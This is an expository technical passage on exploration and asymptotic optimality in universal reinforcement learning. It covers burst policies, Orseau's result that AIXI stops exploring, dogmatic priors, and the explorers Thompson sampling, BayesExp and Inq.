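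A weakly optimal policy must therefore stop making full runs before some step $T$. Let $\nu$ be the same as $\mu$, except that any full run starting at step $T$ or later unlocks a reward of 1 for every "down" after it. From any step $t \ge T$, an agent that always plays "down" receives ¼ for at most $t$ steps and 1 afterwards. The value of doing so is at least

$$t\left[\tfrac14\Big(\frac1t-\frac1{2t}\Big)+\frac1{2t}\right] = \tfrac18+\tfrac12 = \tfrac58.$$

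The policy $\pi$ never makes another full run, so its value is at most ½. The gap is at least 1/8 at every step from $T$ on, so its average cannot tend to zero.

The same environment would cause no difficulty for an agent with a discount factor of 0.9. A reward of 1 that becomes available after 1,000 steps is worth almost nothing to that agent, so the agent loses almost nothing by never looking for it. But the far-sighted agent gives half its weight to rewards that it can discover only by exploring for as many steps as it has already taken.

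Leike's general requirement is that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore infinitely often, each time for an entire effective horizon. Whether it can do this without losing too much reward depends on how long the horizon is compared with the agent's age. The table shows how many steps carry half of the remaining weight under three discount functions.

| Discount weight at step $t$ | At age 10,000 | At age 1,000,000 | Growth |
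|---|---|---|---|
| $0.9^t$ | 7 | 7 | None |
| $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ | about 140 | about 1,400 | Like $\sqrt t$ |
| $1/(t(t+1))$ | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | Like $t$ |

In the second row, one exploration of this length takes up 1.4% of the agent's life at age 10,000 but 0.14% at age one million. The agent can therefore keep exploring forever while its average loss from exploring shrinks toward zero. In the third row, each exploration doubles the agent's age.

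Lattimore and Hutter expected their negative result to extend to every computable discount function whose horizon grows in proportion to age, and asked for a complete classification. Lattimore's doctoral thesis, *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, provided most of it. Leike reports that the thesis proves that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal in all computable environments unless the horizon grows more slowly than time. If the horizon grows more slowly, a weakly optimal agent exists, at least when the horizon never shrinks.

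The 2011 paper describes its weak criterion as the weakest of its kind that still makes sense. A stronger criterion could require, for example, that the number of serious errors grow more slowly than $\log n$ instead of more slowly than $n$. Even the weak criterion cannot be met for some discount functions, so whether an agent can learn at all by this standard depends on how patient it is.

### Exploring in bursts of increasing length

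For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy that is weakly optimal with probability 1 in all deterministic computable environments. It works from a fixed list $\mu_1, \mu_2, \mu_3, \dots$ of these environments:

1. At each step $n$, it begins a burst of exploration with probability $1/n$. The burst lasts about $\log n$ steps, and during it the agent chooses each action by tossing a fair coin.
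2. Outside these bursts, it finds the first environment on the list that agrees with the whole history so far and takes the action that would be optimal there.

In the first million steps, the agent begins about 14 bursts on average, which take up about 100 steps in total. The share of time it spends exploring tends to zero, and so does the share of time when a burst is close enough to noticeably reduce the agent's value.

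Because the list is ordered, the agent eventually stops changing its model, even if the class is infinite. If the true environment is number 1,000 on the list, the agent can change its model at most 999 times, since the evidence never contradicts the true environment. The model it ends up with may still be wrong.

We still have to show that a wrong final model does little harm. The model must correctly predict what happens when the agent follows it, or an observation would have contradicted it. If following it still loses substantial reward at a given step, the model must underestimate the value of some better plan. That plan must earn its extra reward within the effective horizon, say $h$ steps, so following it for $h$ steps would produce a percept that the model rules out.

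If such steps make up a lasting share of the agent's life, infinitely many bursts begin at them. Suppose the agent loses reward by following the model at every tenth step. The expected number of bursts that begin at these steps is then about a tenth of $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1n$, which grows without limit. In each of these bursts that is long enough, the coin tosses match the better plan for $h$ steps with probability about $2^{-h}$. Under geometric discounting, $h$ does not depend on the agent's age, so this probability does not shrink and one of the bursts eventually succeeds. That burst eliminates the model we assumed was final, which is a contradiction. The average loss from following the final model must therefore tend to zero.

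The probability $1/n$ falls slowly enough that the agent has infinitely many bursts. With probability $1/n^2$, it would have only 1.6 bursts on average in its entire life and could miss any later change. With a constant probability of 1%, it would explore for at least a fixed share of its life and lose a fixed share of its reward.

The agent also has to explore in bursts. Suppose it instead explored for one step at a time, again with probability $1/n$, and otherwise played "up". To unlock the reward in $\nu_T$, it would have to explore at three consecutive steps and choose "down" each time, which has probability $1/(8n^3)$. After step 1,000, the chance that this ever happens is below one in ten million.

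Bursts of any fixed length fail for a similar reason. Suppose that "up" gives 0.1, while "down" gives nothing until 20 consecutive "down" actions unlock a reward of 1 from the next step on. With a discount factor of 0.9, playing "down" is worth $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$, slightly better than 0.1. An agent whose bursts last 10 steps would need two in a row, which has a probability of about $1/n^2$ and so may never happen. Every fixed length leaves the agent open to some loss of this kind. The loss can be very small, but weak optimality requires the average gap to go to zero, so the bursts have to keep growing.

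The theorem gives no rate, and the policy can be very slow. If the better plan takes 22 steps, 22 coin tosses match it with a probability of about one in four million. The agent makes about $(\ln n)^2/2$ exploratory moves in its first $n$ steps, or about 26,500 in the first $10^{100}$ steps, so the chance that it has tried the plan by then is less than 1%.

Nobody can run the policy. A random number generator could supply the coin tosses, but no program can produce the list of environments, because the list must contain only programs that always return an answer, and no algorithm can tell in general whether a program will ever finish. Lattimore and Hutter add that the coin tosses can be replaced, with some technical difficulty, by a fixed sequence that passes every computable test of randomness. The policy is then deterministic but still incomputable.

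*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes a weakly optimal agent that is limit computable, meaning that an algorithm can guess the agent's next action and arrive at the correct one after finitely many revisions. But the algorithm doesn't indicate when it has made its last revision, so there is no point at which the agent could act on a guess known to be final.

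Hutter's theorem on self-optimising policies cannot be applied to the burst policy to show that AIXI also succeeds. The theorem requires a comparison policy that does well after any history, but the burst policy does well only on histories it produces itself, because it has to choose the exploratory actions that eliminate wrong models.

One could also avoid choosing a discount function by considering only environments whose total reward is at most 1 and maximising the undiscounted sum of rewards. Lattimore and Hutter note that all their negative results still hold under this rule, but their positive result does not.

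### Whether general agents are still possible

Lattimore and Hutter give several reasons not to take these theorems as bad news for building general agents, even though a machine can run only computable policies.

They leave open whether an agent with a source of true randomness might succeed where deterministic programs fail, although they think it unlikely. Legg had already given an argument for predictors that also works for actions. Suppose a computer can calculate, to any desired accuracy, the probability that the agent will take each action. An environment can then estimate these probabilities to within 0.01 and give a reward of 1 for the action with the lower estimate and 0 for the other. The agent receives at most 0.51 per step on average, while an informed policy receives 1. The gap is at least 0.49 at every step, so the agent is not weakly optimal. Randomness makes strong optimality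 possible and halves the loss that an opponent with the agent's program can cause, but it does not make an optimal agent computable.

A better reply is that the environment that rewards the opposite action is very unusual. It contains a copy of the agent's program, so it is about as complex as the agent. If that program is 1,000 bits long, a universal mixture gives the environment a weight of roughly $2^{-1000}$. Lattimore and Hutter doubt that the world is adversarial in this way, but they make an exception for environments that contain other learning agents, where each side could gain by becoming more complex than the other.

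This reply does not cover the environments with hidden rewards, which are not tailored to any particular agent. If a policy makes its last run of three "down" actions at step 5,000, it fails in every $\nu_T$ with $T$ above 5,000. Each of these environments has a short description and does not need to simulate the agent. A computable agent can handle all of them by testing at steps 4, 8, 16 and so on, but it then has a bad moment at every test.

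Another option is to aim for a smaller class of environments. If they are all computable and a program can list them, a computer with a random number generator can run the burst policy on that class. Lattimore and Hutter's example is the class of finite MDPs with deterministic transitions and rational rewards. The environment that would defeat this agent still exists, but it is outside the class.

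Legg's results for predictors suggest how large such a class can be. A predictor that eventually learns every sequence with a description of at most $n$ bits must itself have a description of about $n$ bits, and some predictor can do this with $n + O(\log n)$ bits. A short program therefore cannot learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity, but a longer one can learn more. Lattimore's thesis similarly concludes that, for agents, some form of learning is usually possible if the class is not too large.

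Lattimore and Hutter point out that in practice people care about how an agent behaves in the near future, whereas an asymptotic criterion sets no deadline. A more useful guarantee would limit the number of steps at which the agent is far from optimal. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) proves such bounds for general environments, with upper and lower limits that agree up to logarithmic factors, but also shows that no finite bound exists for some infinite classes. For deterministic policies, no finite bound exists even for the class that consists of $\mu$ and all the $\nu_T$. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that tests forever has a gap of at least 0.13 infinitely often in $\mu$, and one that stops testing has a gap of at least 0.31 at every late step in some $\nu_T$.

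## Bayesian agents that stop exploring

The burst policy in the last section explores at random times, whatever it expects to find. A Bayesian agent such as AIXI explores only if it expects the information to be worth more than the reward it gives up. This maximises expected reward under its beliefs, but it can prevent the agent from ever finding out that those beliefs are wrong. If the agent believes exploring isn't worthwhile, it doesn't explore, so it never gets the evidence that would change that belief.

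### When another trial is a bad bet

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example simple enough to work out by hand. Action 0 always gives a reward of ½. Action 1 either gives 0 forever, or gives 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent assigns weight ½ to the first case and weight $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each starting step $i$ in the second (1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1, 1/24 for step 2). The discount factor is 0.9.

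At step 0, a trial of action 1 succeeds with probability 1/4, and the agent then earns 1 forever. If the trial fails, the agent loses one reward and can go back to action 0, which leaves a value of $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. One trial is therefore worth

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875,$$

compared with 0.5 for never trying, so an agent that is optimal under these beliefs must explore early in its life.

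Now suppose that the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every starting step up to 100. The later ones had a combined weight of 1/204 at the outset, against 102/204 for "forever", so the weights are now 1/103 and 102/103. Even if we pretend that every remaining starting step would give the agent a value of 1, a plan that begins with another trial is worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103}\times 1 \approx 0.455.$$

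This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries action 1 again.

Suppose there are 103 equally likely worlds, and action 1 never yields a reward in 102 of them. Trying it again loses 0.05 in each of those worlds, or 5.1 in total, and gains at most 0.5 in the remaining one, so it is reasonable for the agent to stop trying it. But if action 1 starts to yield rewards at step 200, the agent is in the remaining world, and it gets half the reward it could at every step from then on.

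The same bound shows that the agent can give up much earlier than step 100. After a failed trial at step $k$, the later starting steps have total weight $1/(k+3)$, and another trial is worthwhile only if this exceeds 1/11, the threshold for the untried arm in the first section. A failure at step 8 or later therefore ends exploration permanently, so the agent makes at most nine failed trials. Waiting raises the probability that action 1 has started to give reward since the failure, but never above $1/(k+3)$.

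Different weights would change when the agent stops exploring, but with a constant discount factor it would still stop eventually. The weights of all the starting steps have a finite sum, so the total weight on those after step $n$ must shrink to zero as $n$ grows. Under a universal mixture, this total may shrink very slowly, because some enormous numbers, such as $10^{100}$, have short descriptions.

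Discount weights of $1/(t(t+1))$ give the agent a growing horizon, so a single lost reward matters less and less as the agent ages. If the trial at step 100 fails, then from step 204 onwards one more trial is better than never trying again, and the agent eventually tries again after every later failure too. Such an agent will stop exploring only if exploring makes it lose more reward as the horizon grows.

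### Learning only about one's own behaviour

Whenever the agent in the example takes action 0, it expects ½ and gets ½. This is a simple case of on-policy convergence, the theorem from the first section that a mixture's estimate of a policy's value approaches the true value along the histories that the policy produces.

The reason is easiest to see when the true environment $\mu$ is deterministic. Whenever the agent receives a percept that the mixture had given probability $p$, Bayes' rule divides the weight of $\mu$ by $p$, because $\mu$ had given it probability 1. The weight can't exceed 1, so if it starts at 1/1,024, the product of these probabilities over the agent's whole life is at least 1/1,024. The agent can therefore receive at most ten percepts that the mixture had given a probability of ½ or less.

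Because the infinite product stays above zero, the product of its factors from step $t$ onwards tends to 1 as $t$ grows. When $t$ is large, the mixture therefore assigns probability close to 1 to everything that will happen if the agent keeps following its policy, so its estimate of the policy's value is nearly right. In random environments, the estimate also becomes accurate with probability 1, though the proof is more technical.

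These probabilities are all for percepts that follow the agent's own actions, so the argument does not limit its errors about other actions. Suppose again that action 1 starts to give reward at step 200. At step 1,000, the agent in the example estimates the value of playing action 1 forever at less than 0.01, although the true value is 1, and nothing it observes will correct the estimate. An agent that seeks information instead of reward does better. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau et al.) describes one that learns to predict the results of actions it does not take.

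### Orseau's theorem

Orseau showed in 2010 that this failure extends beyond one small class or one set of weights, and he returned to the subject in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of general agents, states the theorem that no Bayes-optimal policy is asymptotically optimal in any class that contains all computable environments. In some environment, from some step $t_0$ onwards, the agent's value stays ½ below the best attainable.

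The theorem assumes that the prior gives positive weight to every computable environment, that only evidence changes the weights, and that the discount function is computable. It assumes nothing about whether the horizon grows.

The proof uses an environment $\mu$ with two actions, "stay" and "explore". Staying gives a reward of ½. Exploring gives zero reward for a long stretch and then returns the agent to the start. If the agent explores at step $t$, the stretch lasts just long enough that at most a fraction $1/t$ of the remaining discount weight is left when it ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, the stretch lasts 44 steps at $t = 100$ and 66 steps at $t = 1{,}000$. The discount function must be computable so that a program for $\mu$ can calculate this length.

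1. In $\mu$, staying forever has value ½. Because $\mu$ is deterministic and agrees with everything the agent has seen, its weight never falls below its initial value $w_\mu$. Whenever AIXI is at the start, it could choose to stay forever, so its estimate of its own value there is at least $w_\mu/2$.
2. If AIXI explores at step $t$, its true value in $\mu$ is at most $1/t$, since nearly all the weight falls on zero rewards.
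3. By on-policy convergence, the difference between the estimated value and the true value tends to zero. If AIXI explored infinitely often, the estimate at those steps would stay at or above $w_\mu/2$ while the true value fell to zero, which is a contradiction. AIXI must therefore stop exploring before some step $t_0$.
4. Now let $\mu'$ be the same as $\mu$ until step $t_0$, after which exploring gives a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI receives the same percepts in $\mu'$ as in $\mu$, so it takes the same actions. It stays forever and earns ½ per step, when it could earn 1.

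For example, if $w_\mu$ is 1/1,024, AIXI's estimate is always at least 1/2,048. From step 4,096 on, the true value of any exploration is at most 1/4,096. Each time AIXI explored from then on, its estimate would be too high by at least 1/4,096, and by on-policy convergence this can happen only finitely often.

Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", in which the agent decides that looking for something better than its current behaviour would probably lose more reward than it gained. *From AGI to ASI* presents the same tendency more favourably, describing an agent that "naturally stops exploring" once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. In $\mu'$, though, the agent's predictions are right only for what happens if it stays.

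Because the gap never shrinks, AIXI fails the weak criterion that Hutter had conjectured it would meet. It also fails the strong criterion, which is the one Meulemans and colleagues name when they report his conjecture. Traps don't cause this failure, since AIXI could switch to exploring at any step after $t_0$ and earn the full reward from then on. The weak criterion can be met, since with geometric discounting the burst policy is weakly optimal in all deterministic computable environments, including $\mu'$.

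The theorem applies to agents that maximise expected reward exactly under their mixture, not to every agent that learns by universal induction. Kim and Lee prove that their agent AIQI, which predicts returns directly instead of modelling the environment, eventually comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best attainable value if its hypotheses include the truth.

### The dogmatic prior

In Orseau's proof, AIXI may explore for a long time before it stops. Leike and Hutter show that a badly chosen universal prior can prevent it from exploring at all. They start with any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, and any universal mixture $\xi$. From these they construct an environment $\nu$ that gives the same percepts with the same probabilities as $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. At the agent's first departure from $\pi$, it sends the agent to hell, which means a reward of 0 at that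 step and forever after. They then combine the two:

$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. This is still a universal mixture, because $\xi$ contributes a positive weight for every computable environment. The two coefficients add up to less than 1, which the definition allows, and only their ratio affects the agent's choices. After rescaling, $\nu$ has weight $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\xi$ has weight $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these are 100/101 and 1/101.

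Evidence can't shift these weights while the agent follows $\pi$, because each percept has the same probability under $\nu$ as under $\xi$, so Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor. After a million steps of following $\pi$, the weight of $\nu$ is still 100/101. If the agent departed from $\pi$ once and received any reward, that weight would fall to zero.

The agent compares two values after a history $h$ in which it has always followed $\pi$. If it continues to follow $\pi$, both parts of the mixture predict the same rewards, so this is worth $V^\pi_\xi(h)$, just as if there were no threat. If it departs, it gets nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so this is worth at most

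$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

Following $\pi$ is therefore the only optimal action whenever $V^\pi_\xi(h)$ is above $\varepsilon$. Leike and Hutter call $\xi'$ the dogmatic prior because AIXI conforms to $\pi$, as if to an ideology, to avoid hell.

The agent can depart from $\pi$ only if it comes to expect very little reward from following it. Suppose, for illustration, that $\xi$ estimated the chance of a reward of 1 at each future step as $(s+1)/(n+2)$ after $s$ such rewards in $n$ steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a departure is worth at most 1/101. After 100 steps without a reward, following $\pi$ is worth 1/102, so the agent might depart. But if it gets a reward on one step in fifty, following $\pi$ remains worth about 0.02, and the agent follows it forever.

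A commenter on *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines an agent of this kind that keeps printing "I am stupid". Its operators could try to stop it by withholding all reward. But the commenter adds that if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, even an occasional reward caused by a cosmic ray might keep it printing.

### How badly a dogmatic agent can do

In Leike and Hutter's most striking example, an agent predicts bits and gets a reward of 1 for each correct prediction and 0 otherwise. Let $\pi$ be a policy that predicts every third bit correctly and the rest incorrectly. With the corresponding dogmatic prior, AIXI follows $\pi$ and gets a third of the bits right, while an agent that tossed a coin would get half. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true value of $\pi$ is lowest just after a correct prediction, at about 0.30, which is still far above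 the value AIXI expects from departing from $\pi$.

Solomonoff's method would do well on the same sequence with any universal prior, because a passive predictor sees each bit regardless of what it guessed. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of following $\pi$, including which of its answers will be wrong, but it can't learn whether the other answer would send it to hell unless it tries that answer.

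An agent that cares only about the next reward is an exception. Leike and Hutter remark that it is too hedonistic for any threat of hell to deter it. It escapes because on-policy convergence leads it to expect a reward of almost 0 whenever $\pi$ is about to give a wrong answer, so it has almost nothing to lose by giving the other one. A more patient agent keeps following $\pi$ because it also counts the correct answers that $\pi$ will give later.

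In a bandit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any arm with a positive expected reward, and in an MDP it can keep AIXI in any loop that gives some reward. It can even make AIXI perform almost exactly like any chosen computable policy in every environment. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first 44 steps carry 99% of the discount weight, so the prior only needs to make AIXI copy the policy for that long. Only finitely many histories are possible in 44 steps, so $V^\pi_\xi(h)$ has a lowest value among them. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than that value, AIXI follows the policy for all 44 steps, and its initial value is within 0.01 of the policy's.

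Restricting the environment class can remove the problem. A Bayesian agent that considers only communicating MDPs, and whose horizon grows without limit, is asymptotically optimal by Hutter's self-optimising theorem, whatever its prior. No communicating MDP contains a permanent hell, so the worst threat is a long detour, and any given detour takes up a negligible share of a long enough horizon. With a constant discount factor, the threat of a detour can still deter exploration. If the factor is 0.9 and it takes 100 steps to get back, less than 0.003% of the discount weight remains when the agent returns, so the agent values the detour almost as badly as hell.

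### The indifference prior

If the agent has a finite lifetime of $m$ steps, Leike and Hutter also construct a universal prior under which every policy is optimal, by changing the universal computer $U$ on which the mixture is based. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. Every program for the new computer begins with $m$ extra bits, one for each step of the agent's life. At each step, the computer passes the agent's action to the rest of the program, unchanged if that step's bit is 0 and flipped if it is 1.

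Suppose an agent lives for one step, and a program gives it a reward of 1 for action 1 and nothing for action 0. On the new computer, this program has two versions of equal length, one with the original actions and one with the actions swapped. The versions have equal weight, so each action has an expected reward of ½. Every other program also has two such versions, which together give both actions the same expected reward.

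An agent that lives longer can't learn from its first reward whether its later actions will be reversed, because each step has its own bit, and the bit for step 1 carries no information about the bit for step 2. A lifetime of 1,000 steps has $2^{1000}$ equally weighted combinations of bits. Whatever the agent does, the original program receives each possible sequence of actions under exactly one combination, so the agent's actions don't affect its expected rewards. Its behaviour then depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

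### Are these priors too unnatural to matter?

An obvious objection is that nobody would choose such a prior. One commenter on the LessWrong post says that its example "artificially" gives hell a high probability. Another participant expects that an ordinary programming language, chosen without such a trick, would avoid the problem, but admits that nobody knows this yet. Leike and Hutter themselves say that the computers behind both priors should count as unnatural.

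It is harder to say what makes them so. One test counts the extra bits the rigged computer needs to run a program written for an ordinary one. The computer behind the indifference prior needs 1,000 extra bits for a lifetime of 1,000 steps, so a limit on this number would exclude it. The computer behind the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ needs only seven. To run the rigged computer's programs, the ordinary computer needs enough extra bits to describe itself, the policy $\pi$ and the number $\varepsilon$, which is not many if $\pi$ is a simple rule such as "do nothing". A dogmatic prior in favour of a simple policy can therefore pass the test in both directions. The test also requires choosing an ordinary computer for comparison, and nobody has found a principled way to do so.

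Every ordinary universal mixture already contains the environment $\nu$, and the dogmatic prior only raises its weight. Universal priors therefore differ in how dogmatic they are and which policies they favour. Orseau's theorem also holds for all of them. A well-chosen prior may delay the point at which AIXI stops exploring, but it can't make AIXI explore forever.

Another LessWrong post, *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, argues that a prior always encodes some knowledge, and that an agent behaves reasonably when it declines to explore because it judges the risk too high. Cohen and colleagues also think it reasonable for AIXI to stop, given how dangerous exploration can be. This is a good defence of an agent that has grounds to fear hell, but a weaker one of the dogmatic agent, whose fear comes from the choice of computer and not from anything it has observed.

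The defence also gives little idea of what a Bayesian agent will do. In an online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader asked why agents shouldn't simply aim for Bayes-optimality. The reply was that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior, so how much the agent explores and learns depends on the prior.

### Forced exploration during training

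On-policy convergence holds for whatever policy produces the history, so a trainer could correct the agent by choosing its actions for a while and letting the mixture learn from the results. *responses to all criticisms of aixi* proposes correcting the agent's misconceptions by supplying a suitable history as data. A commenter on *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* similarly proposes a "pure learning" phase, in which operators override the agent's controls. This works at once against the dogmatic prior, because a single forced departure that earns a reward refutes the threat.

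But a forced trial can rule out only the hypotheses it tests. In the example with two actions, suppose that action 1 starts to give reward at step 200 and that a trainer forces the agent to take it at every step from 0 to 100. All 101 trials fail. The weights are then 1/103 and 102/103, the same as after the single failure at step 100, and the agent never tries action 1 again. Training would have to last until step 200, and the trainer cannot know this.

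One can also design a dogmatic prior to survive any given training phase. If the threat applies only to departures after step one million, a million steps of training produce no evidence against it. The commenter who proposed the learning phase concedes that a ridiculous prior would need a ridiculously long phase, but expects all universal priors to lead to the same result eventually. Orseau's theorem still applies after training, because the agent is still Bayesian and its current weights serve as its new prior. However long the training lasted, the agent will later stop exploring and miss a change in some environment consistent with that training.

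Another participant raises a case that no trainer could test, in which the prior gives a large weight to a world indistinguishable from ours except that many good things happen if the sun blows up. This prior makes the agent explore too much instead of too little, and the only experiment that would correct it is blowing up the sun, which is what the trainer most wants to prevent.

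## Agents built to explore forever

A Bayesian agent stops exploring because it weighs each trial against the reward it would have to give up. Three later agents keep the Bayesian mixture but use different rules to decide when to explore. Thompson sampling draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts as if that environment were the true one. BayesExp explores whenever it expects to learn enough. Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, explores at random, with a higher probability when there is more to learn. Given a suitable horizon, each is asymptotically optimal in at least one of the three senses from the first section.

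### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed this method for bandits in 1933. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun suggested it for general environments in 2010, but their convergence proof needed a finite class and two strong extra assumptions. Leike and colleagues do without these. Their version works as follows:

1. Draw one environment $\rho$ at random, using the current weights as probabilities.
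2. Follow the optimal policy for $\rho$ for one effective horizon, $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps.
3. Update the weights and go back to step 1.

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the fraction of the discount weight that the horizon leaves out, and it may be any sequence that falls to zero. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\varepsilon_t = 1/t$, the agent follows a draw for 44 steps around step 100 and for 66 steps around step 1,000.

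In the previous section's example, action 0 always gives ½, and action 1 gives 1 from some unknown step onwards or never. After a failed trial at step 100, the Bayes-optimal agent gives a start after step 100 a weight of 1/103 and never tries action 1 again. A Thompson sampler with the same beliefs draws an environment with such a start about once in 103 draws. If action 1 already gives 1 in that environment, the optimal policy there is to take it at once, so the agent tries again after roughly 8,000 steps on average. If this trial fails too, the weight of even later starts drops to about 1/8,000, and the wait for the next trial is correspondingly longer. But that weight doesn't fall while the agent takes action 0, so another trial always follows.

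Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean in every countable class that contains the true environment $\mu$:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_T}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi_T}_\mu(h_{<t})\big] \to 0.$$

The theorem holds for every discount function. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues mention an application to games in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*. If all players use Thompson sampling and each includes the others' behaviour among its hypotheses, their play converges to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy.

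### Why acting on random guesses works

Suppose first that all environments in the class are deterministic. Some have an optimal policy that is also nearly optimal in $\mu$, so drawing one of these does no harm. In others, the optimal policy would earn more reward than any policy can earn in $\mu$. If the agent draws one of these and follows its optimal policy, it earns less than predicted and rules the environment out. In the rest, the optimal policy would earn less than the agent could earn in $\mu$. Following it may reveal nothing, because $\mu$ may behave exactly as these environments would. But $\mu$ never loses weight, so the agent keeps drawing it or an environment whose optimal policy is equally good. The agent then earns more than is possible in the remaining environments and rules them out too.

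In random environments, a low reward may be bad luck, so the actual proof uses on-policy convergence. The mixture learns to predict what happens under the agent's own policy, which now includes the random draws. Suppose an environment keeps a weight of 0.1. The proof needs the agent to follow that environment's optimal policy through two successive draws, because the horizon can extend past the next draw, and this happens with probability 0.01. An error of 0.01 in predicting the results of that policy would therefore cause an error of at least 0.0001 in predicting the results of the agent's own behaviour. Prediction errors for the agent's own behaviour tend to zero, so those for the optimal policy must too.

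A finite number of environments carries nearly all the weight, so the agent almost always draws one for which this argument works. For such a draw $\rho$,

$$V^*_\mu = V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\mu \approx V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\rho \le V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\rho \approx V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\mu.$$

The two approximations hold because $\rho$ and $\mu$ now give nearly the same predictions for both optimal policies. The inequality holds because no policy does better in $\rho$ than $\pi^*_\rho$. The agent's policy is therefore nearly optimal in $\mu$, even if $\rho$ is not the true environment and the agent never identifies the true one.

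### Explorations that the agent cannot break off

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, as Leike and colleagues show with a counterexample. In the home state, action $\beta$ gives a reward of ½ at every step, while action $\alpha$ gives 0 and takes the agent to a halfway point. From there, turning back means one more step without reward, and going on means two. In environment $\nu_k$, going on leads to a reward of 1 at every step once step $k$ has passed, but in $\nu_\infty$ it never does.

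Suppose the true environment is $\nu_\infty$. The agent keeps drawing environments $\nu_k$ that it has not yet refuted, though less and less often. It follows each draw for a whole horizon, so each time it draws one of these, it reaches the halfway point and goes on. With a discount factor of 0.9, turning back at the halfway point would be worth 0.45, while going on is worth at most 0.405. The agent's value there is therefore at least 0.045 below optimal. With probability 1, the agent returns to the halfway point infinitely often. Leike and colleagues expect that drawing a new environment at every step would make the agent strongly optimal under strong assumptions about the discounting, but they consider this method too inefficient in practice.

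They left open whether the agent is weakly optimal. Cohen and colleagues, in their later paper on curiosity, call it weakly optimal but cite only the paper that left the question open. The answer depends at least partly on the discounting. With weights of $1/(t(t+1))$, the agent is not weakly optimal. The earlier example, where a run of "down" as long as the agent's age can unlock a higher reward, shows why. The agent keeps drawing environments in which the reward can still be unlocked, and each such draw commits it to a run that takes up half its life, which brings the average gap back to at least 1/32. With geometric discounting and draws that last only about $\ln t$ steps, weak optimality is plausible, since the share of bad draws should shrink along with their probability, but none of these papers proves it.

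### BayesExp

Lattimore introduced BayesExp in his thesis. It alternates between the Bayes-optimal policy and a policy that seeks only information. The information gained between a history $h$ and a longer history $h'$ measures how far the agent's weights have moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}(h' \mid h) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu(h')\,\log_2\frac{w_\nu(h')}{w_\nu(h)}.$$

If an agent believes an untried arm is good with probability 1/100, a pull that shows the arm is good gives the agent 6.64 bits of information, and one that shows it is bad gives 0.014 bits, so the expected gain is 0.08 bits. Once the agent knows that a coin is fair, another toss teaches it nothing more about the coin, even though the result is unpredictable. An agent that looked for surprising observations instead would keep tossing the coin forever.

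In Leike's version, the agent uses a threshold $\varepsilon_t$ that falls to zero:

1. It works out the highest information gain that any policy can expect over the next $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps.
2. If this is above $\varepsilon_t$, it follows that policy for all $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps.
3. Otherwise it follows the Bayes-optimal policy for one step.

With a threshold of $t^{-1/4}$, an agent that failed with action 1 at step 100 tries it again at around step 26,000, when the threshold falls below the 0.08 bits of information expected from a trial. Because the threshold keeps falling toward zero, the agent always returns to a question it has not settled.

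The explorations nevertheless take up a vanishing share of the agent's time, because the agent can gain only a limited amount of information. If it starts with 1,024 equally likely environments, it can gain at most ten bits. By step one million, the threshold is 0.032, so on average the agent has begun at most 316 explorations of at most 33 steps each, which take up about 1% of its time. In general, the number of explorations is at most proportional to $1/\varepsilon_t$ and none lasts longer than $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$, so their share of the agent's time shrinks to zero if $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ grows more slowly than $t$. Some threshold satisfies this condition if the horizon grows more slowly than time.

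When BayesExp is not exploring, no policy would let it learn much within its horizon. Its predictions are therefore nearly right for every policy, including those it does not follow, so the policy it predicts to be best is close to optimal. Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly optimal if its horizon never shrinks and the condition on the threshold holds.

### Inq

Cohen and colleagues designed Inq so that it never has to finish an exploration. For every length $m$, it considers the $m$-step plan with the highest expected information gain, which they call an expedition. At each step, it considers the expeditions it could begin now and those it could have begun up to $m-1$ steps ago. It takes the next action of each with probability

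$$\min\Big\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\eta\cdot(\text{expected gain of the expedition})\Big\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant and the agent calculates the gain for the moment when the expedition began. The first term only keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. With the remaining probability, the agent takes the Bayes-optimal action.

To complete a three-step expedition, Inq has to choose to continue at each step. If the probability of that is 1% each time, it completes one expedition in a million. Cohen and colleagues accept this because the value of an agent that had to finish its long expeditions would drop repeatedly, as Thompson sampling's does at the halfway point.

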